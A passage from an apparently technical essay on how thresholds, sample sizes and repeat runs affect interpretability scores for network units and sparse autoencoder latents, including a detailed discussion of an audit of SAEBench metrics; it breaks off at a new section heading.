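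A unit in a convolutional network (the standard type of image classifier at the time) produces a coarse map of activations across each picture. For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations in the dataset. It then enlarges each map to the size of the picture and marks the areas above the threshold. Finally, it compares the marked areas with annotators' outlines of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The overlap score from the previous section (shared area divided by the area that either covers) is called intersection over union, or IoU.

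The three rows of the worked example would have IoUs of 0.22, 0.57 and 0.20. Each unit gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a "detector" if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts it has detectors for.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's mask and a concept cover equally large areas, the unit passes once about 8% of its mask lies on the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of units pass it even in ResNet, the network with the best results. The threshold is still well above chance. Two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the pictures would share about 0.5% of their area, so a unit that just passes overlaps its concept about fifteen times as much as expected by chance. Passing is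 therefore reasonable evidence of some association between unit and concept, but calling the unit a "detector" suggests much more than that.

Bau and colleagues state that changing the IoU cut changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This is plausible if one network's scores are generally higher than another's, but it isn't guaranteed. Suppose layer A has ten units that all score 0.05, while layer B has five that score 0.20 and five that score 0.01. Raising the cut from 0.04 to 0.10 takes A from ten detectors to none, while B has five at both cuts.

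The activation cut affects which labels a unit can get because it sets the size of the unit's mask, which limits the IoU. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers more, IoU can't exceed 0.5% divided by the concept's share. The annotations give every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. A unit whose mask lay entirely on that colour would have an IoU of only 0.055. With a mask covering 4%, the limit rises to 0.44. For a small object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same change lowers the limit from 1 to 0.125. Loosening the activation cut therefore favours colours and other large regions, regardless of what the unit detects.

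Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found this pattern when they varied the activation cut between 0.25% and 4% in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They identified fewer objects with cuts tighter than 0.5%, and looser cuts gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. One unit had responded to paintings and another to horses, but at loose cuts the best label for both was "brown". The researchers chose 0.5% because it suited their aim of finding fine-grained concepts, but the number of units counted as detecting objects or colours depends partly on that choice.

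### Longer labels and unequal cuts

A unit's score also depends on how complicated a label may be. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced single concepts with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. The single-concept label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-part formula covering pitches, courts and baseball fields scored 0.17, and the unit appears to respond to sports fields in general.

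The new label is better, but the unit had already passed the 0.04 cut with the old one. A longer formula can fit the unit's mask more closely, so a fixed cut becomes easier to pass as the permitted length grows. Anyone who compares counts of interpretable units across papers has to check both the cut and the permitted length.

Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For that model, they set the firing threshold at zero instead of at the top 0.5% of activations, and they excluded neurons that fired on fewer than 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs. This 5% minimum suits the model's ordinary neurons, but if applied to tokens, it would exclude most latents of a sparse autoencoder, including latent 4217, which fires on 0.1% of tokens.

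The difference in firing thresholds matters for one of the paper's main results. In the image model, the better a formula explained a neuron, the more accurate the model was on inputs where that neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31). In the language model, the correlation was negative (−0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that the language neurons with simple explanations follow shallow rules, such as predicting a contradiction whenever the word "nobody" appears. Their account may well be right, but the two results also use different definitions of "active": the top 0.5% of activations in the image model and anything above zero in the language model. Repeating the analysis with one definition would show how much of the contrast depends on the threshold.

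### When the conclusion survives a change of cut

In some studies, the conclusion holds at most thresholds even though the count changes. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) counts a neuron as interpretable if its similarity to the best-fitting concept word exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduced the number of interpretable neurons in the scene classifier. At most thresholds, Khan and colleagues could still conclude that later layers have more interpretable neurons and represent more complex concepts, such as objects and scenes, while earlier layers represent textures. At the strictest thresholds, some layers had no interpretable neurons left, so they could no longer compare the layers. They add that the threshold has to be tuned again for every labelling method, because different methods produce similarities on different scales.

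*InversionView* (2024) offers a reason why some conclusions are stable. It collects the inputs whose activations lie within a chosen distance of a given activation and looks for what those inputs have in common. In a model that counts letters, a small distance identified the count as 5, the letter as "t" or "m", and the approximate length of the text. A larger distance identified only the count and the length. The second conclusion is less detailed, but it doesn't contradict the first. The larger set of inputs contains the smaller one, so whatever all the inputs in the larger set have in common is also true of those in the smaller set.

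Firings are nested in the same way, so anything true of every firing above a low threshold, such as 0, is also true of every firing above a higher one, such as 5. The reverse does not hold. In the worked example, every firing above 5 is on the concept, but most firings above 0 are not. Researchers who inspect only the strongest activations are usually tempted to generalize from the high threshold to the low one. A best-matching label may not carry over in either direction, because it only has to match better than the other labels, and the best match can change from "horse" to "brown" when the threshold changes.

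Even the direction of a threshold's effect can depend on the data. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder inside a network for tabular data, such as census records. For each latent, they took the records with the highest activations and searched for a simple rule that described them, for example "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week". They varied the threshold for "highest activations" from 90% to 50% and recorded how many latents got a rule (coverage) and what share of the selected records the rule described (recall). Both measures fell as the percentage fell on a dataset of gestures, but fluctuated without a clear trend on a dataset of spam emails.

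Elhadri and colleagues found in preliminary tests that no single threshold produced rules for every latent, so for each dataset they chose the threshold that gave the most latents a rule. This is a sensible way to build a usable system, but it means the resulting coverage is the best of five attempts. Someone who fixed the threshold in advance should expect lower coverage.

### "Top k" is a threshold

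Reading only the twenty strongest examples also sets a threshold, at the activation of the twentieth example. This threshold depends on the size of the corpus. In the worked example, the top ten of 1,000 tokens are those with activations above 5. In 10,000 tokens of the same kind of text, about 100 would have activations above 5, and the top ten would be about the strongest tenth of those.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed what such a cutoff can hide. They ran the ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. One rule they examined, proposed by Bolei Zhou and colleagues in 2015, counts a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 strongest images show the same object. Under this rule, fc6.1199, a unit in one of AlexNet's later layers, easily qualified as a detector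 of Monarch butterflies, but other measures of the same unit gave a very different impression.

| Measure for unit fc6.1199 | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the top 60 images that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
| Share of all Monarch images that are in the top 60 | 0.05 |
| Contrast between average activations (Monarchs against the rest) | 0.92 |
| Highest informedness at any cut | 0.82 |
| Share of images above that cut that show Monarchs | about 0.01 |

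The second row is low because a list of 60 images can contain at most 4.8% of the dataset's 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, however good the unit is. The list contained 59. The other 1,182 were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them had an activation of zero. A unit could therefore score highly on the top 60 images and respond in almost any way to the remaining Monarchs.

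The contrast in the third row is the unit's average activation on Monarchs minus its average on all other images, divided by the sum of the two averages. It is close to 1 whenever the average on the other images is near zero, even if thousands of those images activate the unit strongly. In another of AlexNet's layers, Gale and colleagues found 1,487 units with a contrast above 0.9, but only 14 with a precision above 0.9 in the top 60.

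Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and its maximum identifies the cut at which the two differ most. The last two rows of the table conflict because Monarchs are rare. With 72 Monarchs at zero, the unit's hit rate can't exceed 0.94 at any cut above zero, so an informedness of 0.82 means a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.12. But 12% of 720,000 other images is about 86,000, against fewer than 1,200 Monarchs. (Gale and colleagues call the share of wrong images above the cut a "false alarm rate". In the terms used here, it is one minus precision.)

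They conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, but acknowledge that this depends partly on what "detector" means. One standard they consider reasonable is that a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some single cut, which means that recall and precision both exceed 0.5 there. The feature in the worked example meets this standard at a cut of 2 but not at 0 or 5. The standard is harder to meet for units that detect rare objects, because precision falls as the object becomes rarer, and each ImageNet class makes up only about one image in a thousand. But it is much more informative than the top 60 alone because it includes the misses.

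Gale and colleagues also examined the three units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for "bus" in three other networks. None came close to meeting the 75% rule. So units that qualified as detectors under one published threshold failed to qualify under another. The thresholds may not explain all of the disagreement, because Network Dissection scores areas within its own annotated pictures, while the 75% rule scores whole ImageNet photographs.

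Top examples have another blind spot, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show with a neuron that fires on pets. Its strongest images are all dogs and cats. The label "pet" fits every one of them, and so does the label "animal". Only images on which the neuron does not fire, such as a bear or a flamingo, reveal that "animal" is too broad. With six images, three of them pets, both labels have a precision of 1, but IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as the predictor and the neuron as the thing to predict, so their "recall" is what is called precision here, and vice versa.)

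### Strong and weak activations

The worked example looks different when we split the tokens into bands of activation instead of adding them up above a cut.

| Activation | Tokens | With the concept | Share with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Above 2, up to 5 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 140 | 5 | 4% |
| 0 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |

The weakest band contains 70% of all firings, and the concept is slightly rarer there than in the text as a whole (5%).

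Strong activations usually look cleaner because a rare concept needs strong evidence. Under superposition, unrelated concepts add small amounts to a feature's activation. Suppose that these amounts are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that the concept raises the average to 4, and that one token in 1,000 carries it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a token with activation z carries the concept are:

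odds = (1/999) × exp(4z − 8)

The probability that the concept is present is 5% at z = 3, 75% at z = 4, and over 99% at z = 5. Most tokens with an activation of 3 therefore activate the feature by chance, even though 3 is much closer to the concept's average than to zero. Higher activations are stronger evidence for the concept, but the quality of the feature is the same at all of them.

However, weak activations are not always noise. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's nonzero activations into clusters, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best formula for each cluster. Different ranges of the same neuron could receive different labels, and in preliminary experiments the network used several ranges to make decisions. They warn that someone who studies only the highest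 activations could judge a network uninterpretable when its lower activations have clear meanings, or interpretable when they don't.

Both possibilities are reasons to draw examples from every range. One practical method is to divide the nonzero activations into bands, label the same number of random examples from each, and report precision per band. The overall precision is then the average of the band precisions, weighted by each band's share of the firings. In the worked example this gives 0.05 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.036 = 0.225, which matches the first row of the original table. Taking an unweighted average of the three bands would give 0.55 and repeat the error of averaging precision over corpora.

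### Measures without a firing cut

Like AUC, average precision needs no firing cut. It moves down the ranking of activations and adds up the precision at each cut, weighted by the recall gained there:

average precision = Σ (recall at this cut − recall at the previous, stricter cut) × precision at this cut

If we treat the activations within each band as tied, the feature in the worked example has an average precision of 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.63 and an AUC of 0.93. Nobody can improve either number by choosing a favorable threshold, which is an advantage over F1.

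But people who use a feature must still choose a threshold, and neither number measures how well the feature performs at the one they choose. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alarm whenever this feature is above zero. Of its 200 alarms, 155 would be false, even though the feature's AUC is 0.93. Now suppose a second feature fires on 30 of the 50 concept tokens and on nothing else. Its AUC is only 0.80, clearly lower than the first feature's, and its average precision is 0.62, about the same as the first's. The second feature is much better for a tool that must avoid false alarms, but only the first is suitable if the tool must catch at least 80% of cases.

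AUC is also insensitive to some badly wrong labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 evaluation metrics by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels and, separately, by adding incorrect ones. A sound metric should drop in both cases. AUC failed, as did scores based only on highly activating inputs, while average precision, F1, IoU and two correlation-type measures passed. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 50 concept tokens in a set of 1,000. If 25 of the labels are deleted, half of the feature's firings count as errors, and its average precision falls from 1 to 0.5. Its AUC falls only to 0.987, because the 25 mislabeled tokens are a small share of the 975 negatives. AUC needs no firing threshold, but that does not by itself make it more trustworthy than F1 and IoU, which need one and still pass. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary conditions, so a metric that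 passes can still have other faults.

Even a score computed without a threshold often needs one later, to decide which features count as detecting a concept. *ExpertLens* (2025) scores each neuron by its average precision for a concept and calls it an "expert" if the score exceeds a cutoff, which the paper varies between 0.5 and 0.9. A fixed cutoff on average precision is stricter for rare concepts than for common ones, because a useless feature scores roughly the concept's prevalence. That is 0.5 if half the examples contain the concept and 0.05 in the worked example.

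### Fixing the cut

A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the best score will tend to overstate the result, even if every threshold is equally good. Suppose that five thresholds all have a true score of 0.70 and that random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best of the five scores would average 0.76. Errors from the same data are usually correlated, so the inflation will tend to be smaller, but rarely zero. The same problem can affect comparisons between models. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) reports that as the firing threshold rose, its metrics shrank and the contrast between models became clearer. A researcher who chose a threshold for its clear contrast and then measured that contrast on the same data could overstate the difference between models.

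Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on separate data or showing the whole curve. For the first option, they can divide the documents into two parts and choose the threshold on the first part by a rule that suits the purpose, such as the highest F1 or the lowest threshold with a precision of at least 0.90. They then apply that threshold unchanged to the second part and report only the result from that part, along with the rule and the threshold. If the rule sets the threshold as a fraction of the highest observed activation, the threshold also depends on how much text the researchers ran.

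When there is too little labelled data to split, or when readers will use the feature for different purposes, it is better to plot precision and recall at every cut and mark the one used in the rest of the paper. For match cuts and interpretability cuts, the equivalent plot shows how many features pass at each value. The ranking of two layers depends on the cut only if their curves cross, in which case the paper should report where.

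## Deciding how many examples, features and repeat runs to use

A measurement of features has at least four sample sizes, and a large value of one does not make up for a small value of another. The autointerpretability test in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, has all four. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a language model over 2 million tokens, picked 1,000 latents per dictionary, and tested each latent's explanation on 14 passages. Chanin later ran the same test five times on one dictionary.

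| Sample size | In this test | Error that a larger value reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens scanned | 2 million | Error in firing rates, and the chance of missing a rare latent |
| Examples per feature | 14 passages | Error in the score of one latent |
| Features sampled | 1,000 latents | Error in the average for the whole dictionary |
| Repeat runs | 5 | Error from random choices in the procedure, such as which passages it draws |

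The dictionary's average score is precise, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across Chanin's five runs, but the scores of single latents are not. Each latent is scored on 14 answers, so one answer changes its score by 0.07. A latent with 12 correct answers scores 0.86, with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.96 if the answers are independent. The test can therefore be used to compare dictionaries that differ by a few hundredths, but not to decide which of two latents has the better explanation unless their scores differ greatly.

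For a fixed budget, precision for single latents comes at the expense of precision for the average. If L is the number of latents and m the number of passages for each, then:

variance of the average = (variance between latents) / L + (variance between answers for one latent) / (L × m)

Suppose that the latents' true scores average 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Here are two ways to spend 14,000 answers:

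| | Standard error for a typical latent | Standard error for the dictionary average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 latents, 14 passages each | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| 100 latents, 140 passages each | 0.031 | 0.010 |

The first suits a claim about the dictionary, and the second suits claims about particular latents. In both cases, the latents have to be a random sample of the dictionary or of a stated part of it.

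### Rare features

If a latent fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it never fires in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So when a latent hasn't fired in n independent tokens, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is about 3/n.

This bound can be used to compare definitions of an inactive latent. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, counts a latent as inactive if it does not fire in 100,000 tokens, and considers about 10% inactive latents satisfactory. It acknowledges that these include very rare latents as well as training failures. By the 3/n rule, an "inactive" latent could fire as often as once in 33,000 tokens, or about 60 times in SAEBench's 2 million. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses ten million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens has a 90% chance of counting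 as inactive under *Llama Scope*'s definition and almost no chance under the other, so a share of inactive latents is hard to interpret without the number of tokens tested.

Rare latents can be among the most interpretable in a dictionary. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised diaphragm on one side, which fired on only 159 of 500,000 sampled tokens but had an explanation with an F1 of 0.97. Across the dictionary, the study found no correlation between firing rate and interpretability. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the diaphragm latent would fire about three times on average and would have a 4% chance of not firing at all.

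Once a latent fires, the relative error of its measured firing rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of firings. An error of 10% therefore requires 100 firings, which takes 1,000 tokens if the latent fires on a tenth of them and 100 million if it fires once per million. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used 100 million tokens to measure firing rates for some of its dictionaries, far more than the frequently active latents need but about right for the rarest ones.

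Labels and explanations need examples of a latent firing as well as its firing rate. Van der Ben and colleagues used samples of 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each. In a sample of that size, a latent must fire about once per 32,000 tokens to yield ten examples on average for its explanation, and about once per 20,000 to have a 95% chance of yielding at least ten. It must fire more often if several firings fall in the same passage. The study required only one activating passage, so some explanations rested on fewer than ten. To obtain about 250 active latents for each model, the researchers sampled 300 from Pythia's dictionary but 2,000 from Apertus's, so the two sets represent very different shares of their dictionaries.

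Requiring a minimum number of examples can also distort comparisons between dictionaries. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* requires each latent to have at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples to still activate it after shortening. The two filters excluded 35% of latents on average in a group of smaller dictionaries. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, they excluded 51% at a width of 65,000 latents and 79% at a width of one million. Comparing these two widths therefore means comparing about half of one dictionary with about a fifth of the other. Scanning more tokens would narrow that difference only for latents excluded because they are rare. The paper also warns that the filtering may favour simpler latents.

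Even the count of tokens can be wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discloses that its original code counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, so its stated cut-off of 0.1% was about 0.094%. The error is small, and readers can correct it only because the paper gives both numbers.

### Why documents are the unit to count

The 3/n bound assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are related. For example, a leaflet about painkillers mentions doses repeatedly, while most web pages never mention them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) relates sparse autoencoders to latent Dirichlet allocation, an older model of text in which each document has its own mixture of topics and each word comes from one of them. If latents behave like topics, their firings will cluster in documents on those topics. *Priors in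 Time* (2025) notes that a language model's activations are correlated across the tokens of a text, although the standard training objective for sparse autoencoders does not account for this.

The clustering makes a large sample of tokens less informative than it looks. Suppose latent 4217's million tokens came from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and all 1,000 firings were in 20 medical documents, 50 in each. The firing rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.094% to 0.106% if we treat the tokens as independent. But another sample of 1,000 documents might easily contain 12 or 28 medical ones. Allowing for this gives an interval of about 0.06% to 0.14%, seven times as wide.

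The upper bound on a silent latent's firing rate changes too. If a latent doesn't fire in any of the 1,000 documents, it fires in at most about 3 in 1,000 documents, with 95% confidence. If it fires 50 times in each of those, it could still fire on 150 tokens per million, whereas the bound would be 3 per million if tokens were independent.

The easiest way to get a reliable confidence interval is to resample whole documents, a form of the bootstrap. One draws as many documents as the sample contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the metric on all their tokens. After about 1,000 such resamples, the middle 95% of the recomputed values is the interval. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies this to 75 Wikipedia articles, with a total target of 32,768 tokens, and ranks the features again in each resample. Repeating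 the ranking is important because the interval then includes the uncertainty about which features rank highest.

With so few documents, the method works poorly for rare features. If a feature fires in only two of 75 articles, about 13% of resamples will contain neither article. If it fires in none, every resample gives a rate of zero and the interval has zero width. In that case, the 3/n bound, with n as the number of documents, is the better choice.

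The same reasoning helps to plan a sample. A researcher needs roughly 140 independent firings to measure a precision of about 0.90 to within 0.05. If firings within a document are near copies of each other, they need to come from about 140 different documents. Latent 4217 fires in 2% of documents, so the researcher must scan about 7,000 documents, or 7 million tokens. The original million tokens contained 1,000 firings, but these came from only 20 documents.

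### Why the maximum drifts

When researchers set a firing cut as a fraction of the highest activation, the cut rises with the amount of text. If activations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, then for n independent tokens:

expected maximum ≈ ln n + 0.58

share of tokens above half the expected maximum ≈ 0.75 / √n

| | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 9.8 | 14.4 |
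| Cut at half the maximum | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Share of tokens above the cut | 0.75% | 0.075% |

For the same feature, a researcher with a hundred times as much text would report a firing rate one tenth as high. Precision would probably be higher and recall lower, for the same reason. The maximum also varies from sample to sample, whatever the sample size. Under these assumptions its standard deviation is about 1.3, enough to change the share of tokens above the cut by a factor of almost two in either direction.

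How fast the maximum grows with the number of samples depends on the shape of the distribution. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates the level that a normally distributed signal exceeds about once in N samples. This level rises from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations as N goes from 10,000 to a million. The paper uses it to predict which latents never fire, and concludes that the prediction hardly depends on N. A threshold at half that level is more sensitive to N, since the share of samples above it falls from about 3% to 0.9% over the same range. Sparse latents often have a few very large activations, so the exponential case may describe them better.

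A percentile, such as the activation that 0.1% of tokens exceed, doesn't drift in this way, and more text only makes its estimate more precise. Another option is to combine rules. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for finding kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, takes up to 50 of the words that activate a latent most strongly and keeps those that are in the top 75% or exceed 25% of the latent's highest activation. One extreme value can therefore remove at most about a quarter of the words. The method also drops latents with fewer than ten nonzero activations.

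### How many examples an AUC needs

An AUC from a small sample can look impressive by luck. If a feature has no relation to a concept, every ordering of the examples is equally likely, and the standard error of AUC around 0.5 depends only on the number of examples with the concept (n₁) and without it (n₂):

standard error = √[ (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂) ]

With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the standard error of a useless feature's AUROC is 0.058, so the feature will score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.018, and the range narrows to between about 0.46 and 0.54.

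The size of the smaller class limits how precise the estimate can be. With 10 examples of the concept and 10,000 without it, the standard error is still 0.091, and collecting more negatives will not reduce it noticeably. This is a problem for rare concepts, because negatives are much easier to collect than positives.

The formula assumes no ties, but sparse latents tie at zero on most examples, which narrows the chance range. With 50 examples of each class, the standard error falls from 0.058 to 0.030 if 90 of the 100 tie at zero. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. It applies to a single feature chosen in advance, because the best of thousands of useless features will often fall far outside the range. The formula is for testing an AUC against chance, and resampling documents is a better way to put an interval around an AUC of 0.80.

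### What SAEBench contains

Repeat runs matter most when people use a score to choose between methods, and SAEBench is the main case. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types on eight metrics:

- Loss recovered is the share of the model's predictive performance that survives when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations.
- Automated interpretability is the autointerpretability test described above.
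- Sparse probing trains a classifier to recognise a labelled concept, such as a text's language, from only a few latents.
- Feature absorption looks for gaps in general latents, such as a "starts with S" latent that is silent on certain words because a more specific latent fires instead.
- RAVEL checks whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language.
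- Unlearning checks whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and leaves other knowledge intact.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the test, described earlier, that tries to remove a classifier's trained bias by deleting latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most important for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether the classifier for that class suffers more than those for other classes.

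Karvonen and colleagues wanted every metric to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed achieves this, but it also hides how much the score varies between seeds.

### Chanin's audit

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of the suite in May 2026. It covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing, along with sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit's first part is the five repeat runs mentioned earlier, on one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average.

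| Test | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
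| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The percentages can mislead when a score is close to zero. TPP has the same standard deviation with 10 deleted latents as with 500, but its coefficient of variation is fourteen times as large because the average score is much smaller. The last column is more useful for comparing dictionaries. With 10 deleted latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by more than the average score for a single run of each to be enough to tell them apart.

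To derive the smallest reliable difference, suppose that someone runs a test once on each of two equally good dictionaries. If each score has variance σ², and the runs are independent, the difference between them has variance 2σ². With a known σ, 95% of differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But σ is itself an estimate, s, from five runs, so the multiplier must come from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

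smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Averaging several runs of each dictionary lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula for S runs each is t × s × √(2/S), with t taken at 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The audit's printed values are about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s. The printed values appear to leave out a factor of √2, so anyone who uses them will mistake some noise for real differences.

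The thresholds are also approximate. With five runs, the true σ could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times s, and s differed by up to a factor of about two among the four dictionaries Chanin tested. When a comparison is close, Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold from the dictionary in question.

### Scores during training and across training seeds

A test of quality should give higher scores as a dictionary trains. Chanin trained four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Two used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch, and two used Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. Most scores improved, but TPP scores with 50 or more deleted latents got worse for all four dictionaries, and SCR scores with 10 deleted latents got worse for both BatchTopK dictionaries. Someone relying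 on those scores would conclude that training had damaged the dictionaries, even though their reconstructions kept improving.

Chanin then trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, differing in one setting, with three random seeds each. For nine of the 34 scores examined, including SCR and TPP with 10 deleted latents, the best variant was different for each seed. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it sounds because, as Chanin points out, three random choices among four variants would all differ 38% of the time. If the best variant were random for every score, about 13 of the 34 scores would have a different one for each seed.

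Breaking down the variance is more informative. For sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance in scores, the training seed for 71%, and the point in training for 24%. The variant's share exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores. Pure noise would produce a share that high less than once in 1,000 trials. The seven were four basic measures (mostly of reconstruction), two sae-probes scores, and the RAVEL score for separating attributes. The exact shares are uncertain because the analysis used three seeds, the minimum it requires.

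Retesting the same dictionary reduces the noise in measurements of that dictionary, which is enough for someone choosing between two published ones. To claim that one design is better than another, a researcher also needs to train new dictionaries with other seeds, no matter how many times they retest the old ones.

### The test with known features

The third part of the audit used *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial activations contain 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature fires on about 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%, and some features can fire only when a more general one does. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on these activations, each with 4,096 latents. One measure of a dictionary's true quality is how closely its latents align, on average, with the known features they are matched to. Chanin used rank correlation to compare each test's ranking of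 the dictionaries with the ranking by this measure (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse).

The correlation for sparse probing on single features was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on the number of latents. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 deleted latents, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score lower at the largest setting. For TPP, it was −0.03 with 10 deleted latents and 0.60 with 500. TPP therefore has no setting that passes both tests. With 10 deleted latents, its scores rise during training but do not track true quality, and with 500 they track quality but fall during training.

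Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP at all. The evidence against TPP seems strong, but the case against SCR with 10 deleted latents is less clear, because its correlation with true quality is similar to that of sparse probing. The main evidence against it is that its score fell during training for two dictionaries and was low for the perfect dictionary mentioned earlier. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data changed, but each of those figures comes from only five trained dictionaries. Correlations between unrelated rankings of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5.

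Chanin rates sae-probes as the most reliable test in the audit. It had the lowest noise and best separated very different dictionaries, after the basic reconstruction measures. The evidence for its validity is indirect, because the audit used artificial data to test sparse probing in general, not the 113 datasets in sae-probes. The score also doesn't depend on the decoder. It stayed at 0.881 when Chanin shuffled one dictionary's decoder directions. A dictionary with random weights still scored 0.745, so a score in the 0.70s is not evidence that a dictionary has learned anything.

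The other SAEBench authors do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper already acknowledges part of the criticism. It says that some metrics are noisy because they cover few labelled concepts, and that the differences between designs in SCR and TPP no longer hold when 500 latents are deleted. It also recommends comparing designs at several levels of sparsity, to avoid mistaking noise for improvement. If the comparisons are independent, a given design would beat an equally good one at all six levels that the paper targets only 1.6% of the time. The margins of 30% to 40% that Karvonen and colleagues report for Matryoshka dictionaries on SCR and absorption are also well above the noise that Chanin measured for SCR. The audit casts more doubt on small improvements, which most papers on new designs report.

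### Errors that more data cannot repair

A larger sample narrows the interval around whatever the procedure measures, even if that is the wrong quantity. Suppose a feature's precision is 0.65 in the population of interest, but averages 0.70 in the researcher's sample because the sample overrepresents easy cases. With 100 firings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.78 and includes 0.65. With 10,000 firings from the same source, it runs from about 0.69 to 0.71 and excludes 0.65. The researcher can correct this bias only by collecting texts in a different way.

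More data does not fix a badly chosen cut either. You can't tell from a million examples with activations above 5 how many false alarms the monitoring tool described earlier would raise with its cut at zero. And if the metric is unsuitable, repeat runs only make its ranking more stable. A thousand runs of SCR with 500 deleted latents would remove nearly all of the seed noise on Chanin's artificial dictionaries, but the better dictionaries would still tend to rank lower.

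## Choosing the layer, the component and the dictionary

A feature's score can change with the layer, the component or the dictionary, even if the text, thresholds and sample size stay the same.

### Activations grow with depth

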